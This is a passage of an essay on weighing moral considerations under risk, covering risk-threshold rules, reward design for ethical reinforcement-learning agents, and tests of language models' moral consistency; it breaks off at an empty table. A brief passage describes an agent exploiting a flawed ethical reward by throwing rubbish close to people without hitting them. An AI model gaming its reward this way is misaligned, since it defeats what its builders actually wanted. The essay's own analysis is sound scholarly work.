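Lee-Stronach ranks options lexically by two expected values, one for the higher consideration and one for the lower, using the lower only to break ties. A doctor choosing between drugs with a 20% and a 1% chance of killing the patient must then choose the safer one. If we instead gave a death infinite disvalue, any chance of a death would also have infinite expected disvalue, and the doctor would have no reason to prefer the safer drug.

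But this would still forbid a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, because the drive might kill someone. Lee-Stronach therefore drops outcomes that are very improbable compared with the option's most likely outcome. The evaluator rescales the remaining probabilities and then calculates expected values. If it drops the fatal accident, driving and staying at home have the same expected number of deaths, so it prefers driving because that relieves the headache.

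Suppose the hospital ignores any outcome less than 5% as likely as the most likely one. Each programme alone has a 4% chance of a violation and a 96% chance of none, so a violation is about 4.2% as likely as no violation, and the committee ignores it. For the two programmes together, the result depends on how the committee lists the outcomes.

| Violation in the pair | Chance | Compared with no violation | Treatment |
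|---|---|---|---|
| Listed as one outcome: | | | |
| In at least one programme | 7.84% | 8.5% | Counts |
| Listed as three outcomes: | | | |
| In the emergency unit only | 3.84% | 4.2% | Ignored |
| In the screening programme only | 3.84% | 4.2% | Ignored |
| In both | 0.16% | 0.2% | Ignored |

The committee must refuse the pair if the committee lists a single outcome and may approve it if the committee lists three. Exempting small risks keeps the rule from forbidding nearly everything, but it also makes the verdict depend on how the committee divides outcomes.

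Martin Smith illustrates the difficulty with a pile of ten million pills, ten of them poisoned and the rest painkillers. Suppose we ignore any outcome with a chance below 1 in 5 million. The chance of handing a friend a poisoned pill is 1 in a million, so we have to consider it, but the chance of handing over any particular poisoned pill is only 1 in 10 million, so we ignore it. If we list all ten million pills separately, we ignore every outcome and have nothing left to evaluate. Lee-Stronach's comparison with the most likely outcome avoids this problem because the most likely outcome is never ignored, but it doesn't specify how finely to divide the other outcomes.

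### Ignoring abnormal outcomes

Martin Smith proposes ignoring outcomes on the grounds that they would be abnormal, not that they are improbable. An outcome is abnormal if it would need special explanation. If a sober driver in a well-maintained car kills someone on a short trip, we expect an explanation, such as that someone tampered with the brakes. If someone picks a pill at random and it turns out to be poisoned, no special explanation is needed.

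Dividing an outcome can't make all its parts abnormal. Someone who spends an hour unprotected in a quarantine ward may have an 80% chance of infection but only a tiny chance in any one second. An infection in that second would still need no special explanation, so she can't ignore it. In Martin Smith's formal model, "X or Y" is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. Dividing outcomes can still change some verdicts, but he proves that the verdicts stop changing once the division is fine enough.

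This also removes the contradiction about the hospital's two programmes. Suppose a violation in either would require something bizarre, such as a clerk forging signatures. A violation in at least one would be just as bizarre, so the committee may ignore the risk from the pair as well as from each programme. If violations would result from ordinary overwork, the committee must not ignore either the individual or the combined risk, whether it votes on the programmes together or separately.

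The drawback is that a risk's probability no longer affects whether the evaluator may ignore it. If the hospital ran a hundred such programmes, each with an independent 4% risk of a bizarre violation, the chance of at least one violation would be about 98%, and the committee could still ignore it. Martin Smith finds it troubling that his framework can treat a highly probable outcome this way. He replies that the framework permits the evaluator to ignore such outcomes but does not require it, and that the evaluator can use a stricter standard of abnormality when the stakes are high.

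The opposite problem is that the rule permits a drive with a 1 in 10 million risk of killing someone but forbids handing over a pill when one in a billion is poisoned. Handing over the pill is a hundred times less likely to kill. Martin Smith thinks the two choices really are different, but a friend with a headache might reasonably care only about which is safer.

### Letting benefits count

In a later paper, *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves that if a fixed limit on an act's own risk permits some risks and forbids others, it can't give the same verdict on every equivalent description of the same conduct. If such a limit forbids both a 6% risk and a 60% risk, it also treats them alike when they are the only options. He recommends rules that compare the available options instead.

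One of them ranks options by the same two expected values without ignoring anything. Like any maximiser, it always permits at least one option. But it would make the hospital prefer a programme with a 3.9% risk to one with a 4% risk, even if the riskier programme did a thousand times as much good.

The other rule uses ordinary expected value but caps how much benefits can count. *Axiological absolutism and risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) had also defended this approach. Suppose a violation counts as −20, the benefit of the first programme as 1, an equal benefit from a second as ½, from a third as ¼, and so on. The total benefit never reaches 2, so it can't justify a certain violation, or even a 10% risk of one. A 4% risk has an expected value of −0.8, so one programme is worth having.

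With these numbers, the combined-risk problem returns. Each programme alone has a gain of 1 and an expected loss of 0.8. Together they have a gain of 1.5 and an expected loss of 1.6, so the pair is not worthwhile. The committee can avoid contradicting itself only by always evaluating all its actions together, which was the difficulty with limiting the total risk. Martin Smith also objects that a ceiling values different people's wellbeing differently. Lee-Stronach answers that the value of doing good depends on whether we wrong anyone in doing it. This could explain why benefits gained by wrongdoing count for less, but it less easily explains why the second group of patients should count for half as much as the first.

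A finite penalty without a ceiling avoids these problems. Huemer proposes that if a violation that is sure to happen has weight W, one with probability p has weight p × W. With a penalty of 20 and benefits that simply add up, each programme has a benefit of 1 and a penalty of 0.8, and the pair has a benefit of 2 and a penalty of 1.6. The committee gets the same answer whether it votes once or twice and however it lists the outcomes. However, a large enough benefit, here anything above 20, would justify a violation that is sure to happen. Huemer finds this acceptable, since the penalty can be very large and he doesn't see what evidence supports an absolute rule over a very strong one. Tarsney thinks a finite penalty gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology.

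The committee can't avoid that consequence by raising the penalty while still accepting small risks. If it accepts a 4% risk of a violation for a benefit of 1, its penalty must be at most 25, so it must also accept a certain violation for any benefit above 25. An absolutist will refuse that trade. But if she approves twenty-five such programmes one at a time, she should expect about one violation for a total benefit of 25, which differs only in that she won't know in advance which patient will be affected.

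## Building competing considerations into a machine

The hospital's committee meets a few times a year and can argue about a hard plan for as long as it needs. A machine that makes thousands of small decisions a day can't do this, so its builder has to settle in advance how the considerations combine. Many builders use reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It gradually learns a policy, a rule for which action to take in each state, that collects as much reward as possible over time. A discount factor between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed the research that applies this method to ethics and found that most designs change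 the reward function or the policy. Designers who change the reward function make the ethical option earn more reward so that the agent will learn to take it.

### Whether one reward can carry several goals

In 2021 the computer scientists David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton published "Reward Is Enough". They claimed that we can understand intelligence and all its associated abilities as ways of maximising reward, and by reward they meant a single number. They accepted that an agent may have several goals, but thought that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives". (A scalar is a single number, as opposed to a list.)

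Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted combinations can miss good solutions. For example, the hospital's compromise, plan F, scores 6 on benefit and 5 on both fairness and consent, which is the average of A, B and C on each consideration. Whatever the weights, F's total is therefore the average of the other three totals, so it can't be higher than all of them. If F scored 4.9 on consent, it would never tie for first place. Yet no other plan dominates it, and a committee that wanted to avoid very low scores could reasonably choose it.

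This objection applies to weighted sums, not to single numbers in general. If the committee valued each plan by its lowest score, F would get 5, against 2 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C, so the committee would choose F using one number per plan. This is harder in reinforcement learning because the agent adds up its rewards step by step. If its goal is to keep the lowest of three running totals as high as possible, a gain in fairness is worth a lot when fairness is the lowest total and nothing when it isn't. The right reward for a step therefore depends on everything that happened before it.

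Vamplew and colleagues also argued that no single number can represent some lexical priorities, which is Debreu's result, and that an agent with a separate estimate for each goal can adapt quickly when the priorities change. If the committee raised the weight on benefit from 0.30 to 0.45, an agent that had only ever received the combined reward would have to learn again from new experience. They also argued that a single reward is a special case, not the general one, because it is a list with one entry. A method that handles lists therefore handles single rewards too, but the reverse isn't true.

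### The axioms behind a single reward

Sutton had earlier proposed what he called the reward hypothesis: everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals this covers. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and of lotteries between histories. One reward function is enough if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms:

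1. Completeness, as defined earlier but applied to lotteries.
2. Transitivity, likewise.
3. Independence. If A is at least as good as B, this stays true when we mix each of them with the same third lottery in the same proportion, and mixing never creates a preference that wasn't there before.
4. Continuity. If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

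If all five hold, there is a reward r(t) and a discount factor γ(t) for each step t, such that for any history h that follows,

value of (t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × value of h

and a lottery is better exactly when its expected value is higher.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had already shown that the first four axioms guarantee one number for each complete history. A builder could then reward each step by the change it makes to that number. But calculating the change might require the whole history, as with the lowest running total, so a program with limited memory may not be able to do it. The fifth axiom allows the reward to depend on the latest step alone.

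Some fairness goals can't be expressed by a single reward for each day's choice. Suppose a hospital robot must serve one ward first on Monday and the other first on Tuesday, in either order. If the reward made both orders optimal, either ward would be an equally good first choice on each day. Serving ward 1 first on both days would then also be optimal, which the goal rules out. The builder can fix this by letting Tuesday's state record which ward the robot served first on Monday. So whether one reward is enough depends partly on how she describes the situation, just as whether a value function is additive depends on how she divides up the considerations.

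An aversion to risk can have the same effect. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses whether its next reward is 0 or 1. If its objective penalizes variance in the total heavily enough, its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it just received. The agent must therefore act differently depending on the first reward, but the two situations look identical unless the state records that reward.

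The theorem doesn't establish whether moral goals satisfy the axioms. If Raz is right that some options are incomparable, completeness fails. An absolute limit may violate continuity.

### Rewards compared in order

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) keeps completeness, transitivity and independence but drops continuity. Its main example is an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without that outcome. Suppose D is such an outcome, and A and C are safe options, with A better than C. Continuity requires some gamble between A and D to be exactly as good as C. No such gamble exists, because any chance of D makes the gamble worse than C, and with no chance of D the gamble is just A, which is better than C.

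In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved that rankings without continuity still have expected values, but each value is a list of numbers in which later numbers only break ties between earlier ones. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to agents that act over many steps. They add an axiom that past events don't affect how the agent ranks what comes next, except that some events make every continuation equally good. The reward for each event is then also a list, and a matrix replaces the discount factor. Zeros in the matrix prevent lower-priority considerations from influencing higher-priority ones. With one disastrous outcome, each list has two numbers. The first measures the probability of avoiding the disaster, and the second is an ordinary reward. In their example, an agent chooses the safer of two routes even though the other has a higher reward, but takes the more rewarding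 route when both are equally safe.

If the environment is finite and the agent discounts later rewards, it always has a policy that is best from every starting state and involves no random choices. But the design has the same fault as Lee-Stronach's expected values, in that the agent would prefer a 3.9% risk to a 4% risk whatever else was at stake. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that the approach only suits goals that can't be traded off, and say such goals may be less common in practice.

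Programs can already learn policies of this kind. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that estimates the value of each action separately for each reward. In each state, it discards every action whose value for the most important reward is more than a small tolerance below the best, then repeats this with the next reward. They prove that the agent converges on the right policy if, among other conditions, the states and actions are finite, the rewards are bounded, and the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference in value between two actions. Builders usually can't know that difference in advance. The guarantee covers only the final policy, and the agent may act unsafely while it learns.

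With a larger tolerance, the agent would treat risks of 3.9% and 4% as equal, but its pairwise verdicts could form a cycle. Suppose the tolerance is one percentage point, and three plans have risks of 0%, 0.8% and 1.6% and benefits of 1, 2 and 3. The agent prefers the middle plan to the safest, because their risks count as equal and the middle plan does more good. It prefers the riskiest plan to the middle one for the same reason. But it prefers the safest to the riskiest, because their risks differ by more than the tolerance.

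### Finding a weight that is large enough

Shakerinava and colleagues note that a simpler single reward may be enough when a builder knows the environment and it doesn't change. Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues developed a procedure called ethical embedding for finding such a reward. It looks for the smallest finite weight on an ethical reward that makes every optimal policy ethically optimal. An ethically optimal policy has the best possible ethical total, and the highest task total among policies with that ethical total.

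Their test case is a game in which rubbish blocks an agent's path. The agent can take the rubbish to a bin or throw it at another agent. The example below adds two further options and uses invented numbers to show the steps.

| Policy | Task total | Ethical total | Weight at which the bin ties with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish at someone | 10 | −3 | 1.67 |
| Push it into someone's path | 8 | −1 | 3 |
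| Take it to the bin | 5 | 0 | – |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | None; the bin is always better |

Taking the rubbish to the bin is ethically optimal, because it does no harm and gets more done than standing still. The combined reward is the task total plus w times the ethical total. For each harmful policy, we divide its advantage on the task by its ethical shortfall. Throwing the rubbish gains 5 points for a shortfall of 3, so the bin beats it when w is above 1.67. Pushing it aside gains 3 points for a shortfall of 1, so the bin beats it when w is above 3. The switch point is the largest of these ratios, which is 3. At exactly 3, pushing the rubbish aside ties with using the bin, so there is no smallest weight that works, and the builder picks one slightly higher, such as 3.1. In this example the milder violation determines the weight, because it gains more on the task per point of ethical shortfall.

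The procedure works in a finite environment because only finitely many policies assign one action to each state. Each unethical policy has a shortfall greater than zero and a limited advantage, so there is a largest ratio of advantage to shortfall. Policies that choose actions at random don't require a larger weight, because their totals are averages of the totals for these policies. This is the bounded-scale exception to Debreu's result, with the weight calculated for one environment.

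With infinitely many options, there may be no weight on harm large enough to prevent it entirely. Suppose a robot can move through a ward at any speed, and that doing h units of harm gains it √h points on its task. If w is the weight on harm, its combined reward is √h − wh, which is highest when h = 1/(4w²). Raising the weight reduces the harm but never brings it to zero, because a small enough amount of harm always adds more to the reward than it subtracts. Such a weight can still exist in other cases with infinitely many options. If the robot gained 5h points instead, any weight above 5 would stop it from doing harm.

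A change in the environment can also make the weight too small. If throwing the rubbish earned 20 instead of 10, it would total 20 − 9.3 = 10.7 at a weight of 3.1, against 5 for the bin. The builder would have to recalculate the weight, and the agent might find the new opportunity before she did. Even without such a change, the bin leads by only 0.1 at a weight of 3.1, so an agent with slightly inaccurate estimates could still learn to push the rubbish aside.

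The procedure also leaves the moral question unanswered, since someone has to produce the ethical total first. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, point out that combining rewards also requires comparing moral theories without a common scale. They warn that a single reward can hide trade-offs and encourage an agent to exploit a poor measure of what matters. If the ethical reward in the game penalises only rubbish that hits someone, an agent trained with the right weight will still learn to throw rubbish close to people without hitting them.

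### When the best policy is a lottery

Some builders limit harm instead of penalizing it, and have the agent earn as much reward as it can within the limit. Suppose the agent faces the same kind of case many times, and its expected harm per case may not exceed 0.3. Act X earns 10 and does 1 unit of harm, while act Y earns 4 and does none. If the agent takes X with probability p and Y otherwise, it expects to earn 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p and to do p units of harm. The best policy is therefore to take X with probability 0.3, which earns 5.8 on average. Always taking Y would earn only 4, and always taking X would break the limit.

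No fixed penalty makes this policy the only optimal one. With a penalty of λ per unit of harm, X is worth 10 − λ and Y is worth 4. The agent always takes X when λ is below 6 and always takes Y when it is above 6. At exactly 6, both acts are worth 4, so this policy is optimal, but so is every other mixture, including always taking X.

Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that limits of this kind violate two of their axioms, and the limit here violates them too. It ranks Y above X because X on its own does too much harm. Suppose we replace each act with a lottery that gives a 30% chance of that act and a 70% chance of Y. Mixing Y with itself still gives Y, which earns 4. Mixing X with Y gives the permitted lottery, which earns 5.8 and so ranks higher. This violates independence, which requires the order of two acts to stay the same when both are mixed with the same thing in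 the same proportions.

Continuity fails too. The permitted lottery is better than Y, and Y is better than X. But any extra chance of X takes the lottery over the limit and makes it worse than Y, so no mix of the lottery and X is exactly as good as Y. We could still give each policy a single number that ranks every policy within the limit above every policy that breaks it, but we couldn't get that ranking by giving each act a number and comparing the policies' averages.

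This design requires the agent to act differently in cases that are identical in every respect. The evaluator is still certain, since "take X in 30% of cases" is a settled verdict. As we saw earlier, drawing a new weight each month would treat patients differently for no reason. Here the reason is that the lottery earns 1.8 more per case than the best policy that never uses chance and stays within the limit.

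Choosing at random seems morally acceptable in some cases. If a doctor can save only one of Park and Quinn and tosses a coin, each gets an equal chance, and neither seems to have grounds for complaint. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) exclude random policies from their system, partly for simplicity and partly because "arguably, randomness is not acceptable in ethical decision making". That seems too strong as a general claim.

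I think the answer depends on what the limit protects. Suppose X takes an hour of nursing time away from the rest of the ward, and the ward can spare enough for three patients in ten. The limit then rations a shared resource, no patient has a better claim to X than another, and a lottery is a fair way to choose. But suppose the unit of harm is staff treating a patient without asking her. If that wrongs her, it doesn't help her that seven other patients escaped it. A limit on the average doesn't settle whether the hospital may treat anyone this way. A rule that applied to each patient separately would forbid X every time, and the hospital would lose the 1.8 points.

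A rota that gave X to three patients in every ten would avoid random selection, but it would still treat identical cases differently, and patients who knew the rota could time their arrival. Real differences between patients do more to reduce the need for a lottery. Suppose X gains 8 points over Y for one patient in five and 6 points for everyone else. The best policy gives X to everyone in the first group, which uses 0.2 of the limit, and to one in eight of the others, which uses the remaining 0.1. With finer differences, only the few patients at the margin would face a lottery.

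The program must also check the limit before the draw, not after. Once the draw has selected X, the expected harm is 1, and a program that checked again would stop. An auditor comparing two identical cases needs a record of the draw to distinguish a lottery that is working properly from a program whose verdicts contradict each other.

### Planning with several moral theories

Other designs keep the considerations separate for longer. Kolker and colleagues built a planner with a separate way of evaluating policies for each moral theory, so it can use numbers for one theory and, for another, record only whether the agent broke a rule. It chooses between policies using hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. For each way a choice could turn out, the planner evaluates whether the choice would be a mistake in hindsight, given the information available when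 it was made.

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) explains this with one of Hansson's examples. You can have an apple, or toss a coin and win a holiday in Hawaii if it lands heads. If you toss and win, you have nothing to regret. If you lose, you can still defend the decision, because you had a good chance of something much better than an apple. If you take the apple, you give up that chance. So you should toss the coin, and you can conclude this without working out how many apples a holiday is worth.

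In the planner, each possible outcome of a policy supplies an argument for that policy. One argument "attacks" another if, according to some moral theory, its outcome is better and its policy had better prospects beforehand. The second condition protects someone who took a reasonable risk and was unlucky. A policy's non-acceptability is the probability, summed over the theories, that it ends in an outcome open to attack. The planner chooses the policy with the lowest total. If stakeholders rank one theory above another, the higher theory can block attacks by the lower one.

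The test case is a dilemma about a diabetic, Hal, who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to take it. In a simple version, a delivery will arrive in two hours, and Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each hour he waits, so his chance of surviving the wait is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If he steals the insulin now, there is a 60% chance that both live, 15% that only Hal dies, 15% that only Carla dies, and 10% that both die. If each death counts as −10, stealing has an expected value of −5 and waiting has −8.4.

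Suppose we compare these two policies using a utilitarian theory and an absolute ban on stealing, ranked equally. Waiting violates the utilitarian theory in the 84% of cases where Hal dies. Stealing violates the ban in every case, even when both people live. If we count each theory once per outcome, waiting scores 0.84 and stealing scores 1, so Hal should wait and will probably die. The score measures how likely a violation is but not how serious it is, so a theft counts as much as a death.

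Kolker and colleagues ran experiments on a longer version with ten-minute steps, in which Hal might get caught on the way, leave money for Carla or fail to find the insulin.

| Moral theories | What Hal does | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's, ranked equally | Steals | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare ranked first | Waits | 0 |
| Hal's welfare ranked first | Steals | 0 |
| Both kinds of welfare and a ban on stealing, ranked equally | Steals | 0.237 |
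| Hal's welfare and a ban on stealing without compensation, both ranked above Carla's welfare | Steals and leaves the larger sum | 0.147 |

Adding the ban doesn't stop the theft here. It raises the figure by only 0.128, presumably because Hal often dies or gets caught before he can steal anything. So when the theories conflict, the planner still recommends a policy and gives a measure of how much there is to regret. Kolker and colleagues treat a case as a moral dilemma when even the best policy has a figure above zero. An auditor can also see which outcomes are objectionable under each theory, which a weighted total wouldn't show.

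But the planner adds the theories together at the last step, so it still faces the problem of comparing them. Negated non-acceptability is a value function over policies. Since the attacks on a policy come from its rivals, adding or removing a policy can change the scores of the rest. The method is also slow, because the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Its designers recommend it only for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny.

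### Filtering actions through reasons

A machine can also work out its obligations before it pursues its task. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes an agent that does this with Horty's default rules. The agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge, where it may knock people into the river. People also sometimes fall in, and they will drown unless it rescues them. One rule requires the agent to rescue anyone in the water, and another forbids it to push anyone off the bridge. A reasoning unit works out from the morally relevant facts which obligations apply, and other parts of the program carry them out. For example, a filter can block movements that would push someone off, while a separately trained network performs rescues.

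The agent learns these rules case by case from a "moral judge", which could be a group of people with a stake in the system. If the agent passes a drowning person and carries on with its delivery, the judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds that rule. The judge can also teach the agent which of two rules has priority when it can't obey both.

When the two rules conflict, this design gives a definite obligation and the reason for it, without calculating a total. The same morally relevant facts lead to the same obligation each time, unless the judge has changed the rules. If the agent hasn't learned which rule takes priority, Horty's logic supports two coherent sets of duties, as it did for Park and Quinn, and the agent needs another rule to choose between them.

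An agent that uses no weights can still harm one person to help another. Dargasz considers an agent that has learned to put rescue first and therefore pushes someone off the bridge to save a drowning person. She says its reasoning is arguably sound and its conduct morally justifiable. Many people would disagree, especially since the push may leave someone else to drown. The agent reaches this verdict because of the order of two rules, whereas the surgeon in Transplant needed a large number of lives to outweigh the harm.

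A fixed order also ignores how likely a rescue is to succeed, and Dargasz discusses the neglect of consequences and probabilities as a criticism of her framework. The agent would put rescue first whether its chance of reaching the swimmer was 90% or 1%. The builder could limit the rule to rescues that are likely to work, but she would then have to say how likely, which is the problem that risk limits raised for the hospital's filter.

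Ghasemi and Crowley think that rules encoded in advance work badly in ambiguous or changing situations, and they suggest using a filter only for non-negotiable limits. A "context router" would then choose whether a policy based on character or one based on consequences should govern the case. When the two policies conflict, the selected one would determine the output, so two similar cases could get opposite verdicts if the router classified them differently. This is a proposal, not yet a working system. Ghasemi and Crowley want to train the router by reinforcement learning among other agents, and they ask whether such designs end up reducing all ethical guidance to one reward. If the router does learn by maximising a reward, that reward determines which policy governs each case, and an auditor would have to examine it as closely as the weights in a weighted sum.

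## Testing an evaluator for consistency

An auditor can read the hospital's formula, but many evaluators have no written formula. A language model that gives moral advice has no stored weight for consent, and a committee may never write its weights down, so the auditor has to work from their verdicts alone. She can repeat a case, reword it, change the options offered, look for circular preferences, and see how the choices respond when the trade-off rate changes. It is best to run the tests in that order, because she can't interpret a change in any later test until she knows how much the verdicts vary when the same case is repeated.

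### Repeating the case

The auditor submits identical text several times to an evaluator that has no record of its earlier answers. A program that computes a fixed weighted sum will return the same plan every time. A language model's answers will usually vary, but a few repetitions may not reveal the variation. If a model departs from its usual verdict in 5% of runs, twenty runs have a 36% chance of all agreeing. The auditor would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one departure.

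Van Nuenen gave language models 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or say that they needed more information. Over three identical runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict on 96.1% of the dilemmas and DeepSeek V3 on 86.6%, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B in between.

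An unstable verdict often indicates a close case. In all four models, dilemmas whose verdicts varied on repetition were also more likely to get a different verdict after rewording. If ten runs split six to four, an evaluator can report that the case is close instead of giving the first run's verdict.

### Rewording the case

Van Nuenen compared edits that should make no difference to the verdict, such as an added remark about the weather, with two larger changes to the text. One retold the story in the third person, and the other kept the first person but dropped the forum's customary phrases. Van Nuenen also left some stories unchanged and varied the instructions, either by asking for the explanation before the verdict or by moving the instructions to the system prompt, the part of the input that developers normally use to set a model's general behaviour. The table gives the percentage of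 verdicts that changed. Its first column gives the percentage of dilemmas on which three identical runs did not all agree.

| Model | Identical runs disagreed | Trivial edits | Retelling | Explanation first | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 21 | 39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 13 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 27 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 30 | 21 |
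| All four | 8.3 | 7.5 | 24.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 |

The trivial edits probably had some effect beyond random variation, although Van Nuenen concludes that they had little, since 7.5% is below 8.3%. The 8.3% is how often a model's three verdicts were not all the same, whereas the 7.5% is how often one new verdict differed from the most common of three. A model that departs from its usual verdict in 5% of runs will give differing verdicts across three runs about 14% of the time. Random variation would therefore be smaller if it were measured the same way as the effect of the edits.

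The retellings clearly affected the verdicts. They account for the 37.9% of dilemmas, mentioned in the first section, whose verdicts stayed the same after trivial edits but changed with the point of view. It is less clear that the change of narrator was responsible. The first-person retelling changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third person, so much of the effect may come from dropping the forum's style. The evaluation prompts also varied with the story's format, and the last two columns show how much changing the prompt can affect verdicts.

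A changed verdict may also be a reasonable response to new information. Van Nuenen concedes that even a careful retelling can alter what readers infer about someone's intentions. In one dilemma, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink tea although caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody when he ended by asking whether he was at fault, but three blamed him when the researchers replaced the question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". His opinion afterwards doesn't change what he did, which he had already described, though perhaps his confidence is evidence that he was overbearing at the time.

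An auditor can often separate the two explanations by stating the suspected information in both versions. If she thinks a third-person story seems more trustworthy, she can add to each version that a witness has confirmed the facts. If the verdict still changes, trust in the narrator was not the reason.

This excuse is weaker for changes to the instructions, because moving them to the system prompt adds nothing to the story. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when given the same prompt repeatedly, yet moving the instructions changed its verdict in 39% of cases. So an evaluator that always gives the same answer to the same text may still depend heavily on how the question is set up. Longer deliberation didn't remove the problem. Changes to the instructions altered 19.4% of verdicts from four models that reason at length before answering (o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude with extended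 thinking).

### Contradictions within one moral theory

An evaluator could also contradict itself because it moves between moral theories. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tried to rule this out by holding the theory fixed. They wrote four scenarios and nine prompts for each, with three prompts apiece in the style of deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express. Three small open models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) answered all 36 prompts. Gemini-based programs and human annotators then translated the 108 responses into logical statements, and the researchers looked for contradictions between responses to the same scenario under the same theory.

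The headline contradiction rate of up to 78% comes from one scenario under one theory, where seven of nine pairs of responses conflicted. Of the 36 combinations of model, scenario and theory, 24 had no contradictions. Overall, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%.

Even that figure may be too high, because the prompts often differ in substance. The scenario with the 78% rate concerns a woman with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. One prompt is about whether it is morally correct to lie to her, and another is about whether it is morally correct to tell her the truth. A consistent evaluator should often give opposite answers to these questions. In a scenario about library funding, one prompt includes the claim that distributing funds evenly brings large benefits to rural readers, and another includes the claim that it would reduce total library use. A utilitarian should take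 these different facts into account.

The translation into logic can also create contradictions. In the library case, one Llama response described even funding as "morally justifiable" and the "morally correct" decision, and the translation made it obligatory. In the other response, favouring busy branches could be justifiable too. The two responses contradict each other only if even funding is required, because both policies can be permitted at once. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that the translation may lose nuance and that their prompts may contain unintended cues. Their method is still useful for finding passages that a person should check, but an auditor should compare the original answers before counting a conflict between two formulas as a contradiction.

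### Changing the menu

If an evaluator picks C from A, B and C, it should still pick C when B is removed or when someone adds a plan that is worse than C in every respect. An evaluator that rescales its scores according to which plans are available can fail this test, as in the example of plans D and E.

The menu of options sometimes carries information, just as wording does. The polite diner had a reason to leave the last apple, and the hospital had a reason to refuse A once it had given up A+. After a failure, the auditor should ask what changed when the option was added or removed. If nobody can name a morally relevant difference, the evaluator's verdicts are inconsistent.

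The available verdicts matter as well as the available plans, because an evaluator that must choose from a fixed list can look more decided than it would if it answered freely. Van Nuenen also gave the models the stories with no instructions and no list of verdicts, and another model then sorted the replies into the original categories. No verdict appeared in 21% of replies, and the share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The sorting was uncertain, since two people who tried it on a sample agreed on only about two-thirds of the replies.

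A short list of plans can mislead the auditor in the same way. If the hospital's evaluator can choose only between plans A and C, she can't discover that it would have ranked plan F, the compromise, above both. She should include intermediate options in at least some tests.

### Looking for circles

To look for circles, the auditor asks for a verdict on every pair of plans. With ten plans there are 45 pairs. If the evaluator always picks a winner, she needs to check only groups of three, because any longer circle contains a circle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a circle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D form one. If the evaluator allows ties, she must also check that whenever A ties with B and B ties with C, A ties with C, as a value function requires.

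Random variation makes circles harder to interpret. Suppose the auditor repeats each comparison many times and records the most common verdict. She may find a circle even though the evaluator uses a consistent ranking in every run, as in Condorcet's voting pattern but with runs in place of voters. For example, the evaluator might rank the plans A, B, C in a third of its runs, B, C, A in another third and C, A, B in the rest. It then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each in two-thirds of runs.

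Adding up the three frequencies can rule this explanation out. In a single ranking without ties, at most two of these statements can be true: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Over many runs, the frequencies therefore can't add up to more than 2, provided that the question doesn't affect which ranking the evaluator uses. In the example they add up to exactly 2. If each preference appeared in 80% of runs, the sum would be 2.4, which no mixture of consistent rankings could produce. The auditor should allow for sampling error.

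If the rankings still form a circle after these checks, the evaluator isn't using a single value function, but the circle doesn't show which part of the evaluator to repair. The cause could be a threshold that depends on the other plans, a tolerance for small differences in risk, or a rule that counts how many considerations favour each plan.

### Choices at different trade-off rates

Comparing plans in pairs is slow, and an evaluator may give consistent answers only because the pairs are easy. Economists use a more demanding test, in which the chooser divides a budget between goods at changing prices. Each choice counts as a comparison with everything else the chooser could have afforded.

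Suppose the hospital has a fund to buy extra points of benefit and consent for its plan. Its choices in two successive years are as follows.

| Year | Price of a point of benefit | Price of a point of consent | Budget | Points bought (benefit, consent) | Cost of the other year's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
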